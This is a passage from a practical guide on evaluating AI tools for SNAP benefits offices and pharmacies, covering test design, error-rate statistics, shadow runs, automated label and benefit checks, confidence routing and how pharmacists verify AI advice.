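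The second reviewer is worth the cost. If a single expert gets 3% of answers wrong, a 300-case test has about nine errors in its answer key, so a perfect tool would score 97%. If two experts each get 3% wrong and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on about one case in 1,100. The experts should work separately, before anyone sees the tool's answers, because an expert who reads a fluent wrong answer first may accept it. Where they disagree, a third person can settle the case or drop it as ambiguous.

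Each question also comes with a card listing five facts about the client, such as age, disability and employment, and the researchers could change these one at a time. In 25 of the 770 questions, the right answer depends on the card. For example, a client over 60 can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, but a 40-year-old without a disability can't. A tool that gives both clients the same answer hasn't applied the rule. In most of the other questions, changing the client from a man to a woman should make no difference, so if the answer changes, testers can tell the tool has a fault without looking up the right answer.

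A pharmacy can use the same method with returned labels, complaints and its log of near misses, which are errors that staff caught before the medicine reached the patient. A benefits office should add decisions that hearing officers overturned, even if it starts from the SNAP questions, because those questions come from data with few wrongful denials.

A test based on common mistakes people have made in the past will leave out rare mistakes, including some of the worst. It will also leave out mistakes that mainly AI tools make, such as citing a policy that doesn't exist. The office has to write test cases for both.

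Gosciak and colleagues released 500 of the questions to agencies and researchers and withheld 270, which users can request separately if they worry about contamination. A model trained on the published questions could score well by memorizing them. An office can likewise show the vendor half of its test cases and withhold the rest. If the vendor fixes errors found with the withheld cases, the office needs new cases for the next test.

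### One chatbot, three scores

Gosciak and colleagues tested Nava's chatbot on the 89 questions in their study, and it answered 85% correctly. They had also divided these questions into four overlapping sets of 45 for caseworkers to answer, and the chatbot scored 76 to 82% on those sets.

Every set scored below the whole, probably because the sets overlapped. Each question appeared in two sets on average. If the 13 or so questions that the chatbot missed had also averaged two appearances, they would have produced about 26 errors across the four sets. The reported scores imply at least 35, so the missed questions must have appeared more often than the others, unless changes to the client cards also lowered the scores. A vendor could raise or lower its headline figure by several points by choosing the mix of questions.

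The 85% is also less precise than it looks. With 89 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77 to 91%.

When the researchers asked the same 89 questions without answer options, the score fell to 76%. Many of the failed answers dwelt on minor points and never addressed the question. Multiple-choice questions hide this weakness because the options show the model what the question is about, and one of them is always right. With four or five options, guessing alone would score 20 to 25% on average.

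A test set should include questions as staff really word them, with the abbreviations and gaps left in. In Nava's July 2024 case study, *Experimenting with AI-powered tools in public benefits*, an early chatbot's accuracy depended on how people worded their prompts. A caseworker in the middle of an interview might type "20yo in college home summers, on case?" and leave out the fact that decides the answer, which a good assistant would ask for.

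Some test cases should have no right answer until someone supplies more information. *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?*, an informal trial by Propel, which makes an app for SNAP recipients, included such a case by accident. When staff asked ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork to fill in an application, they typed a phone number with too many digits. Both agents entered the first ten. Claude noted the error but didn't ask for the correct number. A multiple-choice test can't detect this behaviour unless "ask the client" is one of the options.

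### What other published tests show

Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests general-purpose models on the questions SNAP clients ask. On October 12, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 76.93%. SNAP policy experts validated about seven criteria for each question, and the score is the share of criteria that a model's answers met, not the share of questions it answered correctly. An answer that met six minor criteria but got eligibility wrong could score 86% on that question.

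An AI model also does the grading. Vals AI chose Claude Opus 4.7 after comparing four candidates with human experts. It agreed with the experts on 80.6% of 124 criteria, but in seven cases it passed something an expert had failed. Claude models lead the results table, and the grader could be biased towards related models. The comparison with experts doesn't rule this out, because it used answers from a GPT model. An office that wants to grade with AI should have people regrade a sample, including every answer that involves a grave error.

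The findings about where the models failed are more useful to an office. The models had trouble with local office procedures, recent policy changes such as those affecting immigrants, and questions that combined several rules. In the original study of 12 models, the models averaged 28.2% when they had to answer at once and 52.7% when they could ask follow-up questions. Ponak, in *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI*, also found that models had trouble with the 2025 law, though this was a 30-question pilot using small and mostly older models such as GPT-4o mini.

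A model's size can greatly affect its accuracy. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), models received the text of an eligibility rule and an applicant's details. On the English-language requirement for UK citizenship, all the leading models tested got every case right, while GPT-5-nano, a smaller and cheaper model, got 48.8% right. A vendor could demonstrate a tool with a large model but run it on a small one to save money, so the test report and the contract should both name the exact model.

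There is less evidence on document reading. Nava's 2024 case study reports that a GPT-4o prototype reliably identified document types and correctly judged whether documents met SNAP requirements, but it gives no accuracy figures. An office testing a document-reading tool should score each field separately, because a wrong pay period matters far more than a misspelled street. It should also count the documents with at least one error. If a tool gets 99% of fields right and its errors are unrelated, about one in ten pay stubs with ten fields will contain a mistake.

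High exam scores are of limited help in choosing a tool for medication tasks. *From Small to Large* (2026) compared 14 models on 3,076 medical multiple-choice questions. The top four, Qwen 3.7 Plus, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash, had overlapping confidence intervals on every benchmark, so even a test this large couldn't separate them. Exam questions also don't resemble the work of turning a prescriber's shorthand into a label. The evaluation of MEDIC, a system built for that task, is more relevant.

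### Pass marks and the rule of three

An office can set a tool's pass mark from the number of errors it is willing to let through. Suppose it handles 20,000 pay stubs a year, its staff catch 60% of the document reader's mistakes, and it will accept 80 wrong incomes a year. Staff miss 40% of the mistakes, so the document reader can misread at most 200 stubs, or 1%. If staff catch only 20% of the mistakes, the limit drops to 100 stubs, or 0.5%.

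The office then has to decide how many test cases would show that the reader is good enough. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if the office finds no errors in 300 cases, it can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 1%.

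If a tool makes no errors in n independent cases, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. The probability of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the error rate. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for small p gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. To support a claim of "under 0.1%", the office needs 3,000 cases with no errors.

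A test that allows no errors can easily fail a good tool. A tool that errs on 0.3% of cases, well inside the 1% limit, has only a 41% chance of getting through 300 cases without a mistake. A larger test can allow a few errors and still support the claim that the tool is within the limit. If the test has 775 cases and allows three errors, the same tool has a 79% chance of passing.

| Errors in the test | Cases needed to support "under 1%" |
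|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 1 | 475 |
| 2 | 630 |
| 3 | 775 |

The office must choose its row of the table before testing starts. If it plans for 300 cases, finds one error, and then keeps adding cases until the tool passes, it will approve bad tools more than 5% of the time.

Here is how the marks might look for three levels of consequence. The limits are illustrations, and each office should derive its own.

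| Consequence | Example | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Harm probably comes before discovery | Weekly methotrexate labeled daily | No grave errors in at least 300 hard cases, and a pharmacist still checks every label |
| Serious, but staff or the household may find it in time | Wrong income from a pay stub | At most 3 errors in 775 cases (under 1%) |
| Minor and easy to correct | Wrong date in a refill note | At most 5 errors in 210 cases (under 5%) |

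This arithmetic depends on the cases being independent. A tester could make 3,000 label cases by combining 30 ways of writing "once weekly" with 100 patient names. But if the tool misreads one of those phrases, it will probably do so for every patient, so the test contains only about 30 independent cases. The same is true of the thousands of variants a tester can make from the SNAP questions by changing the client cards. These variants are useful for finding faults, but they don't support a claim of "under 0.1%".

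### Rare errors need their own sample

Even a test on 3,000 independent cases can miss the error that matters most. Suppose one label in 2,000 is for weekly methotrexate, and the tool turns one in ten of those into a daily dose. The tool would then make this error on one label in 20,000. A random sample of 3,000 labels would contain an average of 1.5 weekly methotrexate labels, and 22% of such samples would contain none. Testing on a sample of this kind would catch the error only 14% of the time, while testing on a separate sample of 30 weekly methotrexate labels would catch it 96% of the time.

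The pharmacy should report the two samples separately. If the tool makes no errors on 3,000 routine labels and three on 300 hard ones, the combined error rate of 0.09% looks excellent, even though the rate on the hard labels is 1%.

Finding enough hard cases takes effort. If one in 2,000 prescriptions is for weekly methotrexate, an average independent pharmacy would fill about 34 of them a year and need almost nine years to collect 300. It could pool records with other pharmacies or write artificial cases, but people tend to write phrases they already know, so the artificial cases may miss a dangerous one.

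Even if a tool makes no mistakes on 300 test labels where an error could be fatal, its true error rate could still be nearly 1%. In a shop that produces 34 of these labels a year, that could mean one potentially fatal error every three years, so pharmacists still have to check them.

### Languages and household types

An average can hide a high error rate for one group. If a tool errs on 1% of 900 English cases and 10% of 100 Spanish ones, its overall error rate is 1.9%. Spanish prescription labels need a grader who reads Spanish well and knows pharmacy. If a translation leaves the "once" in "take once a day" in English, an English speaker may not notice the error, but "once" means "eleven" in Spanish.

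The rule of three applies to each language separately, so 300 error-free cases in English are no evidence about the tool's error rate in Vietnamese. Testing ten languages to the same standard would take 3,000 cases, with two experts for each. Many offices won't be able to afford this, but they can limit the tool to the languages they have tested.

A test can also have too few questions about some types of household. Of the 89 questions that Gosciak and colleagues used, 86 concerned households in which everyone was a US citizen, and only three concerned households that mixed citizens with ineligible noncitizens. A chatbot could get all three wrong and still score 97%. Vals AI acknowledges that its test has too few questions on citizenship and immigration, an area where the 2025 law changed the rules. An office that serves many immigrant families has to write its own questions on these topics.

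Testers can use the client cards for an easy first test. The tester runs each question twice, changing only one fact that shouldn't matter, and counts how often the answer changes. A model can answer the same question differently when asked again, so the tester should also repeat the unchanged version. If answers change in 2% of plain repeats and 9% of the pairs that differ only by gender, the tool is probably treating men and women differently. This test doesn't check whether the answers are correct, so a tool that passes may still give wrong answers to both men and women.

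### Shadow running

In a shadow run, the tool processes live cases, but staff decide as usual without seeing its output. Someone then compares the tool's output with the staff's decisions. Live cases expose the tool to conditions that test sets tend to lack, such as photographs of crumpled pay stubs, a new employer's payslip, or the rush on the first of the month. The run should be long enough to include at least one such rush. Live cases also contain real names and incomes, so the privacy terms with the vendor have to be in place first. A benefits office should ask FNS whether the run counts as part of a pilot that the office must report.

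Reviewing only the cases where the tool and the staff disagree misses those where both make the same mistake. Suppose an office compares 2,000 pay stubs and finds 90 disagreements. A reviewer decides that the tool was wrong in 50, the staff in 35, and both in 5. The review would find 55 errors by the tool and 40 by the staff, but none of the errors on which they agreed.

The reviewer then checks 300 of the 1,910 stubs on which the tool and staff agreed and finds 3 where both were wrong, perhaps because a confusing layout made two weeks' pay look like one. At that 1% rate, the 1,910 stubs would contain about 19 shared errors. Adding these brings the tool's total errors to about 74, or 3.7%, and the staff's to about 59, or 3%. Because the sample contained only three errors, the number of shared errors could be from about 4 to 55, so the office shouldn't rely on the exact figures.

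A shadow run also creates an ethical problem. If the tool reads "weekly" where the technician typed "daily", the pharmacy can't let the label go out just to avoid affecting the comparison. One person who isn't handling the prescription should see serious disagreements immediately and stop the prescription if needed. The pharmacy can still record the technician's original entry and count it as an error.

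### Testing with staff, then deciding

A shadow run can't show whether staff will catch the tool's mistakes, because they don't see its output. The office next runs a test on practice cases, some with wrong output planted by the testers. One group of staff works with the tool and a similar group works without it, as in the randomised experiment that Gosciak and colleagues ran with their questions. The office then compares the groups' final decisions and the time they took. It shouldn't plant errors in live cases, because a missed error could hurt somebody.

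Testing a tool together with the staff who check its output can change the decision on whether to use it. Suppose the document reader makes mistakes on 3.7% of pay stubs. If staff catch half of those mistakes and add few of their own, the final error rate is about 1.9%, lower than the 3% for staff working alone. If they catch only one in ten, the final rate is about 3.3%, and the office would be worse off with the tool.

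The final decision can differ by task. A pharmacy might let the tool draft English directions for tablets, ban it for Spanish labels until the pharmacy has tested them, and reject it for injections. Someone other than the manager who bought the tool should compare the results with the pass marks. The written record should give the model's version, the test results for each group, and the reasons for any exception, so the next person to test the tool knows what passed.

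### Retesting after a change

A test result applies to one version of a tool under one set of rules. Newer models are often better. In August and September 2025, Propel asked 44 models whether someone with $10,000 in the bank could get SNAP, and it reported the results in *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions*. GPT-3.5 suggested that the savings might rule the person out. GPT-5 explained that 37 states and Washington, DC, had dropped the asset limit for most applicants. Propel advises repeating test questions as new models come out, since they may correctly answer questions that earlier models got wrong.

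A tool that answers correctly in testing could get worse at its job if the vendor switches to the newest model, even in good faith. On Vals AI's October table, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66.51% and the later GPT-6 Sol scored 56.63%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about six points below Claude Opus 5. The contract should require notice of any change and let the office keep the old version until the new one has passed testing.

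Changing the prompt, the standing instructions the vendor gives the model, can have similar effects. For example, if the vendor adds a line asking for shorter answers, the model might leave out an exception.

The best way to compare two versions of a tool is to run both on the same cases and look at the answers that changed. If the old version gets 20 of 500 cases wrong and the new one gets 25, the difference could easily be chance. But the new version may have fixed 10 old errors and introduced 15 new ones. Staff can read those 15 in an hour, and they might find a serious error, such as a weekly medicine labeled as daily.

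Pharmacies should also test a tool when the formulary (the list of medicines that a pharmacy or insurer uses) changes. If a generic maker's tablets are new to an image tool, the pharmacy can photograph them and test the tool on the photos before putting the first delivery on the shelf.

After a policy change, the answer key needs updating before the tool does. With a key that predates the 2025 law, a chatbot that wrongly exempts the parent of a 16-year-old from SNAP work requirements would pass, and a corrected chatbot would fail. Gosciak and colleagues warn that their questions may need updating to reflect changes in federal policy. If each question cites the rule it is based on, an auditor can quickly find the ones affected.

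An office that revises its test should also run the old version of the tool on the new questions. Otherwise, it can't tell whether a higher score means the tool improved or the questions became easier. The same model can score differently when the test changes. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62.1% on the June 2026 edition of Public Benefits Bench, which Vals AI has since archived, and 68.1% on the next edition, while Claude Fable 5 fell from 71.7% to 70.43%.

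Full retests are expensive, so an office can keep a set of perhaps 50 of its most serious cases and run it after every change, however small. It should also run the set once a month, because a vendor may update a model without telling its customers. When there is a new model or a major change in the law, the office should repeat the full test and the shadow run.

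## Automatic checks and routing by confidence

Even a tool that has passed its tests will get some live cases wrong, and a person checking hundreds of mostly correct outputs will miss some of the errors. Software can help by comparing each output with facts already on file, blocking outputs that can't be right, and sending doubtful ones for a fuller review. This works well for errors that break a written rule, but much less well for wrong outputs that look normal.

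### Checks on a label

The simplest check is for missing fields. A program can reject any tablet direction that omits the number of tablets, such as "Take by mouth daily." It can also multiply the tablet strength by the number of tablets a day and compare the result with the drug's maximum daily dose.

Some limits depend on the patient. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US nonprofit, recommends in its *Targeted medication safety best practices for community pharmacy* that order-entry systems set oral methotrexate to weekly by default and require a cancer diagnosis before they accept a daily order. This protects people with arthritis without blocking cancer treatment. A pharmacy with an AI drafting tool should apply the same rule to the finished label, because the tool could overwrite the default set at order entry. For drugs dosed by weight, ISMP wants software to check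 the dose against the patient's weight and warn staff when a new weight differs sharply from the last one. That could catch a weight in pounds entered as kilograms.

Software can also compare the label with the original prescription, but it has to compare meanings, not just words. *Structuring medication signeturs as a language regression task* gives the example of "take 200mg every day" and "take one tablet by mouth every day", which can mean the same thing. Some prescriptions contradict themselves, for instance when a prescriber adds "take 2 pills a day" without deleting "take 1 pill a day" from the template.

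The comparison can also miss instructions outside the directions field. Health IT Answers' *Prescribing Clarity Isn't Optional* describes a prescription that told the patient to take five tablets "as directed", while the regimen was in a notes field. The pharmacy's software didn't capture the notes, and the technician missed them. A program that compared the label with the directions field could have found no mismatch. It would be safer for the program to treat "as directed" as a missing frequency and stop the prescription until someone finds the regimen.

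### Checks on a benefit

In outline, a household's SNAP benefit is the maximum for its size minus 30% of its net income, so a program can recalculate it. If the maximum were $800 and the household had $1,000 in net income, the benefit should be $500, and a figure of $530 would mean the calculation was wrong. But recalculation won't catch a wrong income, so the program also needs to check the income against other evidence in the file. For example, if a pay stub covers 14 days but the case record describes the pay as weekly, one of them must be wrong.

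Fixed rules can also decide whether a household qualifies. *Confidently Wrong*, written by the makers of one such system, describes how a language model turns policy into formal rules and a conventional program applies them to each case. The program gave the expected answer in all 225 test scenarios. This shows it applies its rules consistently, but if the model misread the policy when writing a rule, the program will repeat that mistake in every case the rule covers.

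*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated a broader check in which a language model flags mismatches between the documents, the caseworker's entries and the calculation before the state pays. Under the paper's main assumptions, reviewing cases by statistical risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining risk scores with these flags.

That result depends on figures that Chohlas-Wood assumed rather than measured. In the simulation, 80% of errors visible in the file raise a flag, 80% of flags are real, and a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag and corrects 80% of the real errors. Each correction therefore takes about 8 minutes of staff time. If only 20% of flags were real, it would take about 31 minutes. The advantage held across a wide range of assumptions, but he describes generative AI's ability to find SNAP errors as largely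 unproven. The system also can't find income from a job the applicant never mentioned, because the file contains no trace of it.

### Checks on a citation

When an assistant answers a policy question, software can easily check whether the cited passage exists. It searches the official manual for the quoted words and rejects the answer if it can't find them. It should also check which state the passage applies to and when it was in force, because a passage that predates the July 2025 law could still pass a text search.

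Checking whether the passage supports the answer is harder. Suppose an assistant cites the real rule for the medical travel deduction but applies it to a 40-year-old without a disability, whom the rule doesn't cover. To catch this error, the software has to compare the rule's conditions with the facts about the client.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) takes this approach for CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. Its system checks a county's explanation for a decision against the applicant's circumstances and a set of formal rules based on the state's policy manual. The cases came from published appeal decisions and may not resemble ordinary cases. The system can also check explanations only against rules that someone has encoded. An office without encoded rules could ask a second language model whether the passage supports the answer, but that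 model might make the same mistake as the first.

### How MEDIC drafts a label

The best-documented example of a language model surrounded by fixed checks is MEDIC ("medication direction copilot"), which Amazon Pharmacy tested in its own operations. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how MEDIC drafts directions in three stages.

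First, hundreds of pharmacy rules expand abbreviations and correct common misspellings in the prescriber's text. For example, "1 tab po qd" becomes something close to "one tablet by mouth once daily".

Next, DistilBERT, a small language model, marks the parts of the direction: the verb ("take"), the dose, the route, the frequency, and extra information such as "for pain". It is meant to record what the prescriber wrote, even if the direction is wrong.

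In the last stage, a conventional program looks up the drug in a catalog, fills in missing components where the catalog has a value, and puts everything in a fixed order. The language model labels words but doesn't write the sentence, which leaves little room for made-up details.

Pharmacy specialists labeled the components in 1,000 real prescription directions for training. The team then recombined these components into 10,000 artificial directions, because the model did much worse when trained on the 1,000 alone. On another 10,000 artificial directions, the model misclassified six of 160,484 components. Both artificial sets were generated the same way, so this test was easier than one on real prescriptions.

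The final stage also applies five guardrails. MEDIC gives no suggestion, and leaves the technician to type the direction, in any of these situations:

- A component conflicts with the catalog, such as the verb "apply" for a tablet.
- The model finds two values for the same component.
- There is a dose but no verb, for a drug that needs one.
- There is no frequency.
- The drug is a tablet or capsule and there is no dose.

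None of these is certain to stop "once daily" on a methotrexate label. The direction has a frequency, so it would pass unless the catalog listed methotrexate as weekly, and the catalog has values for only some components of each drug. A pharmacy would still want the ISMP rule. A separate MEDIC function compares what a technician types with the prescriber's text and flags any difference, so it should catch a technician typing "daily" instead of "weekly".

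### What MEDIC's results show

Experts reviewed suggestions for 1,200 prescriptions and counted the errors that would have caused a near miss if a technician had accepted them. A T5 language model trained on 1.5 million past directions produced 1.51 times as many of these errors as MEDIC (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 2.31). The best version of Claude 2.1, a general-purpose model given ten examples in its prompt, produced 4.38 times as many as MEDIC (3.13 to 6.64). One of Claude's errors added a bedtime dose of insulin, which could be lethal.

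Claude 2.1 dates from 2023, so its result is weak evidence about current models. In Stanford University's *AI ‘copilot’ reduces prescription errors that put patients at risk*, Mohsen Bayati, one of the researchers, suggests that models may make such errors because training barely penalises small changes in wording, such as turning a weekly schedule into a daily one.

MEDIC's advantage over T5 came from declining hard prescriptions, not from drafting better directions. Its guardrails blocked about 20% of suggestions. On the other 80%, T5 had only 0.58 times as many potential near misses as MEDIC. If MEDIC had 100 in total, T5 would have had 58 on the prescriptions that MEDIC handled and 93 on those it declined. T5 was therefore roughly six times as error-prone on the declined prescriptions as on the rest, though the 20% is rounded and the intervals are wide. T5 might have beaten MEDIC if it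 had used the same guardrails.

The comparison also makes MEDIC look better than it is, because a blocked suggestion counts as no error. A technician then has to type the direction, and technicians probably make more mistakes on hard prescriptions too.

When MEDIC replaced an older system that combined rules with machine learning in Amazon's live operations, near misses involving directions fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26 to 40%). This was a before-and-after study, so other changes at the pharmacy could explain some of the fall. The paper's summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety website, gives the fall as 3%, but the paper reports 33% throughout.

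Near misses are also an awkward measure because they include only the errors that pharmacists catch. Suppose technicians sent pharmacists 300 wrong directions before the change, and pharmacists caught 80% of them, or 240, so 60 reached patients. Near misses then fell by a third, to 160. Technicians may have sent only 200 wrong directions, of which pharmacists still caught 80%, so 40 reached patients. Or technicians may still have sent 300, and pharmacists, reassured by tidier directions, caught only 53%, so 140 reached patients. A pharmacy can't tell which happened from near misses alone, so if it uses this measure, it should also audit directions that pharmacists approved.

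MEDIC's flagging function caught 95.1% of 795 direction errors from the pharmacy's records. The test included only errors that pharmacists had already caught, so it doesn't show how often MEDIC flags correct directions or whether it catches errors that pharmacists miss. Pais and colleagues acknowledge that the function performed differently in live use, but they don't say by how much.

Amazon employed some of the researchers, supplied the data and approved the research. The paper gives near misses only as ratios, for confidentiality, so a pharmacy can't tell whether MEDIC gets 1% or 5% of directions wrong, or use MEDIC's error rate in the break-even rule. Westbrook, Wabe and Raban (2024) commented in *Using AI to improve medication safety* that reducing medication errors for patients will take more than translating prescriptions into plain English.

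Companies have since used similar tools much more widely, but there is less public evidence about them. Chain Store Age's *CVS Health embeds AI into pharmacy dispensing* reports that CVS uses language models to read prescribers' directions and separate logic to calculate how long the supply will last. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Surescripts Report Highlights Data Quality, Automation Improvements in E-Prescribing* (2026), Surescripts' tool for converting free-text directions into a standard format was involved in 12.7% of the company's e-prescribing transactions in 2025. Neither report gives an error rate.

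### Routing by confidence

A guardrail either blocks an output or lets it through. Many AI tools can give a confidence score, which an office can use to decide which outputs need a full review. In a hypothetical example, a document reader processes 1,000 pay stubs and gets 50 wrong. The office sends the 200 with the lowest confidence scores to full review, and these contain 35 of the errors. The other 800 still contain 15 errors, a rate of 1.9%.

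At two minutes each, the 200 reviews take 400 minutes. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors in those stubs, they find 28. Spreading the same 400 minutes over all 1,000 stubs would allow 24 seconds for each, and if reviewers caught 40% of errors at that speed, they would find only 20. Routing is better here, but checking every stub would find more errors if the quick checks caught more than 56% of them.

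The office can choose the cutoff by applying the break-even rule to each confidence band. The last column below uses the earlier figures, in which a check costs $2, catches 80% of errors, and wrongly stops 1% of correct outputs, and each wrongful stop costs $50.

| Outputs, least certain first | Average stated confidence | Errors | Actual accuracy | Review pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
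| First 100 | 90% | 22 | 78% | $14 |
| Next 100 | 95% | 13 | 87% | $23 |
| Next 200 | 97% | 8 | 96% | $78 |
| Last 600 | 99% | 7 | 98.8% | $267 |

The office should fully review the first 200 if each error costs $50, and everything if each costs $500. The legal duties and minimum checks apply whatever the score.

### When the tool is confidently wrong

Routing by confidence can't catch an error that gets a high confidence score. Suppose an employer redesigns its pay stubs and puts the year-to-date total where the pay for the period used to be. The tool might misread all 30 stubs from that employer with 99% confidence, and none would go to full review.

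Some offices may try to measure confidence by asking a model the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. *Confidently Wrong* shows how this can fail. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 7 of 68 scenarios wrong on an invented spacecraft law with nested exceptions. When the researchers ran each of those seven scenarios ten times, every answer was wrong. A more detailed prompt reduced the wrongful rejections from seven to four but added 20 wrongful approvals. By April, the model offered under the same name got most of the seven right, so a confidence cutoff chosen in March could already have been out of date.

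### Testing the scores

To test a tool's confidence scores, the office runs it on cases with known answers, groups the outputs by confidence score, and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If a tool is well calibrated, about 90% of the outputs it scores at 90% confidence are correct. The tool in the table is overconfident in its lowest band, where average confidence is 90% but only 78% of outputs are correct. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of outputs in each group, is called the expected calibration error. Here it is only 2.3 percentage points because the 600 outputs in the top band outweigh those in the lowest band.

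For routing, giving wrong outputs lower scores than right ones matters more than calibration. A tool that gives every output a score of 95% and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for choosing what to review. An overconfident tool can still be useful if it ranks its outputs well. The T5 model in the MEDIC study had a more dangerous fault than overconfidence alone, because its scores were misleadingly high on the hard prescriptions.

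The top band needs the most test cases because it has the fewest errors. With 7 errors in 600 outputs, the true error rate could be from about 0.5% to 2.4%. The office should also check the scores separately for each language and type of document.

### Letting the tool decline

A tool can also decline to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this, because a guess may earn a point and "I don't know" never does. They propose setting a confidence target, t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a 90% target, a wrong answer loses 9 points. At 80% confidence, a model's expected score is then 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1, for answering and 0 for declining.

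An office can score its own tests this way if they include cases with no right answer. *Approaches for extracting daily dosage from free-text prescription signatures in heart failure* kept prescriptions from which nobody could work out a daily dose, so the tools it compared had to recognise that the information was missing. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining questions they should not answer. Those models are now old, so an office should test the one it plans to use. It should also report how often the tool declines, because a tool could avoid all errors by declining every case.

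### Checking with a second model

A second model could check the first one's output, but it would miss any errors the two models share. Suppose the first model makes 50 errors and the second catches 80% of those it doesn't share. If they share none, 10 errors remain. If they share 30, the second model catches 16 of the other 20, and 34 remain.

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. When Pais and colleagues gave the same prescriptions to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini in 2023, all three wrongly added "by mouth" to the same prescription. In *Confidently Wrong*, three of four setups using leading models failed the same one of 20 insurance scenarios. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time.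 On questions with four options, wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time.

The second model is more likely to help if it reads the original pay stub rather than the first model's summary, and answers before seeing the first model's answer. The office should measure how many of the errors the first model actually made are caught by the second, and how often the second flags correct outputs as wrong.

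Adding a person to a model's check may help more than adding another model. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* cites a crossover study by Ong and colleagues in which physicians working with a language model found significantly more medication errors than either did alone.

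## How pharmacists confirm AI output

Having a person confirm a model's output helps only if that person can tell when the model is wrong. Lester and colleagues measured how well pharmacists do this when verifying products, in a randomised trial run between January and May 2023 with the pill-image model described earlier. There seems to be no comparable trial of pharmacists confirming AI-drafted label directions, so a pharmacy has to judge which of the findings apply to text.

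### Thirty pharmacists, 200 vials each

Each pharmacist compared 200 photographs of filled vials with reference pictures of the right medicine and clicked "accept" or "reject". They worked alone for one block of 100 and had the AI's advice for the other. Half of the pharmacists got a plain display with checkboxes for the pill's imprint, color, shape and score (the groove for splitting it). Four green ticks meant "accept", and anything else meant "reject".

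The other half also saw a histogram of the model's uncertainty. The model makes 50 predictions for each photograph, with random parts of its network switched off each time, and the histogram shows the probability each prediction gave to the answer. A single green peak means the predictions agree, and a flat, multicolored spread means they don't.

The researchers put the wrong drug in 24 of every 100 vials. They also chose many photographs that the model misreads, which cut its accuracy from 98.46% to 79%. The model's advice was wrong for 18 of every 100 vials. The paper reports 21% because it also counts three cases in which the vial held the wrong drug and the model mistook it for another wrong drug, so "reject" was still the right advice.

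The table shows the share of correct decisions. Decisions made without help can't be sorted by advice, so the column for them repeats one figure for all the wrong drugs and another for all the right ones.

| In the vial | AI's advice | Vials per pharmacist | No help | Plain display | Uncertainty shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug | Reject (right) | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug | Accept (wrong) | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
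| Right drug | Accept (right) | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug | Reject (wrong) | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

The second row shows the dangerous case, in which the AI advises approving a misfilled vial. Lester and colleagues conclude from it that showing uncertainty protects against this bad advice, but each pharmacist saw only two such vials. With 15 pharmacists in each group, 76.7% is 23 correct decisions out of 30 and 83.3% is 25. Pharmacists without help would have got about 24 right. The difference could easily be chance. Everyone also saw the same two misfills, so even a larger difference might only reflect something about those photographs.

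Another reason to doubt the protective effect is that the histogram showed high certainty when the AI approved the wrong drug, as Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025) report in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*. The display didn't flag those two vials as doubtful, so if it made pharmacists more careful with them, it did so in some other way.

The last row is much better evidence of overreliance, because it covers 240 decisions for each display. Pharmacists rejected 45 good vials with the plain display and 33 with uncertainty shown. At the no-help rate, they would have rejected about 13. Some of that increase may not be due to the advice, because the no-help block used different photographs, and a vial that is hard for the model to identify may be hard for a person too.

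### The same results at realistic error rates

Across all trials, pharmacists were right 91.3% of the time alone, 94.2% with the plain display and 93.1% with uncertainty shown. These percentages reflect the study's unusual mix of vials. To see how the displays might affect work in a pharmacy, suppose that 1.5% of 10,000 vials are misfilled and that the AI's advice is right for 98.5% of the correctly filled vials and 98.5% of the misfilled ones.

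The AI would then flag about 148 of the 150 misfills and wrongly approve the other two. With the plain display, pharmacists would miss 8.2% of the flagged misfills (about 12) and 23.3% of the wrongly approved ones (about 0.5 on average), for a total of roughly 13. The other figures come from the same calculation.

| Per 10,000 vials | No help | Plain display | Uncertainty shown |
|---|---|---|---|
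| Misfills missed | 28 | 13 | 6 |
| Good vials rejected | 530 | 105 | 590 |
| Share of rejections that are justified | 19% | 57% | 20% |

Pharmacists using the plain display have fewer misses and fewer needless rejections than those working alone. Showing uncertainty prevents six or seven more misses than the plain display but adds about 490 needless rejections, or roughly 75 for each miss it prevents. It is the better display if a missed misfill costs more than 75 needless rejections. That threshold is about $150 if each rejection only requires a $2 recheck, and about $750 if staff have to refill the vial at $10. Giving someone the wrong blood thinner could cost far more than that, while dispensing another maker's version of the right vitamin would probably cost less.

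The plain display takes less staff time overall. Pharmacists decided faster when they were shown the AI's uncertainty. When the AI wrongly rejected a good vial, for example, they took 7.61 seconds instead of 9.28. But even the largest difference in the trial, 1.9 seconds, would save only a little over five hours across 10,000 vials, while 490 rechecks at two minutes each would take about 16 hours.

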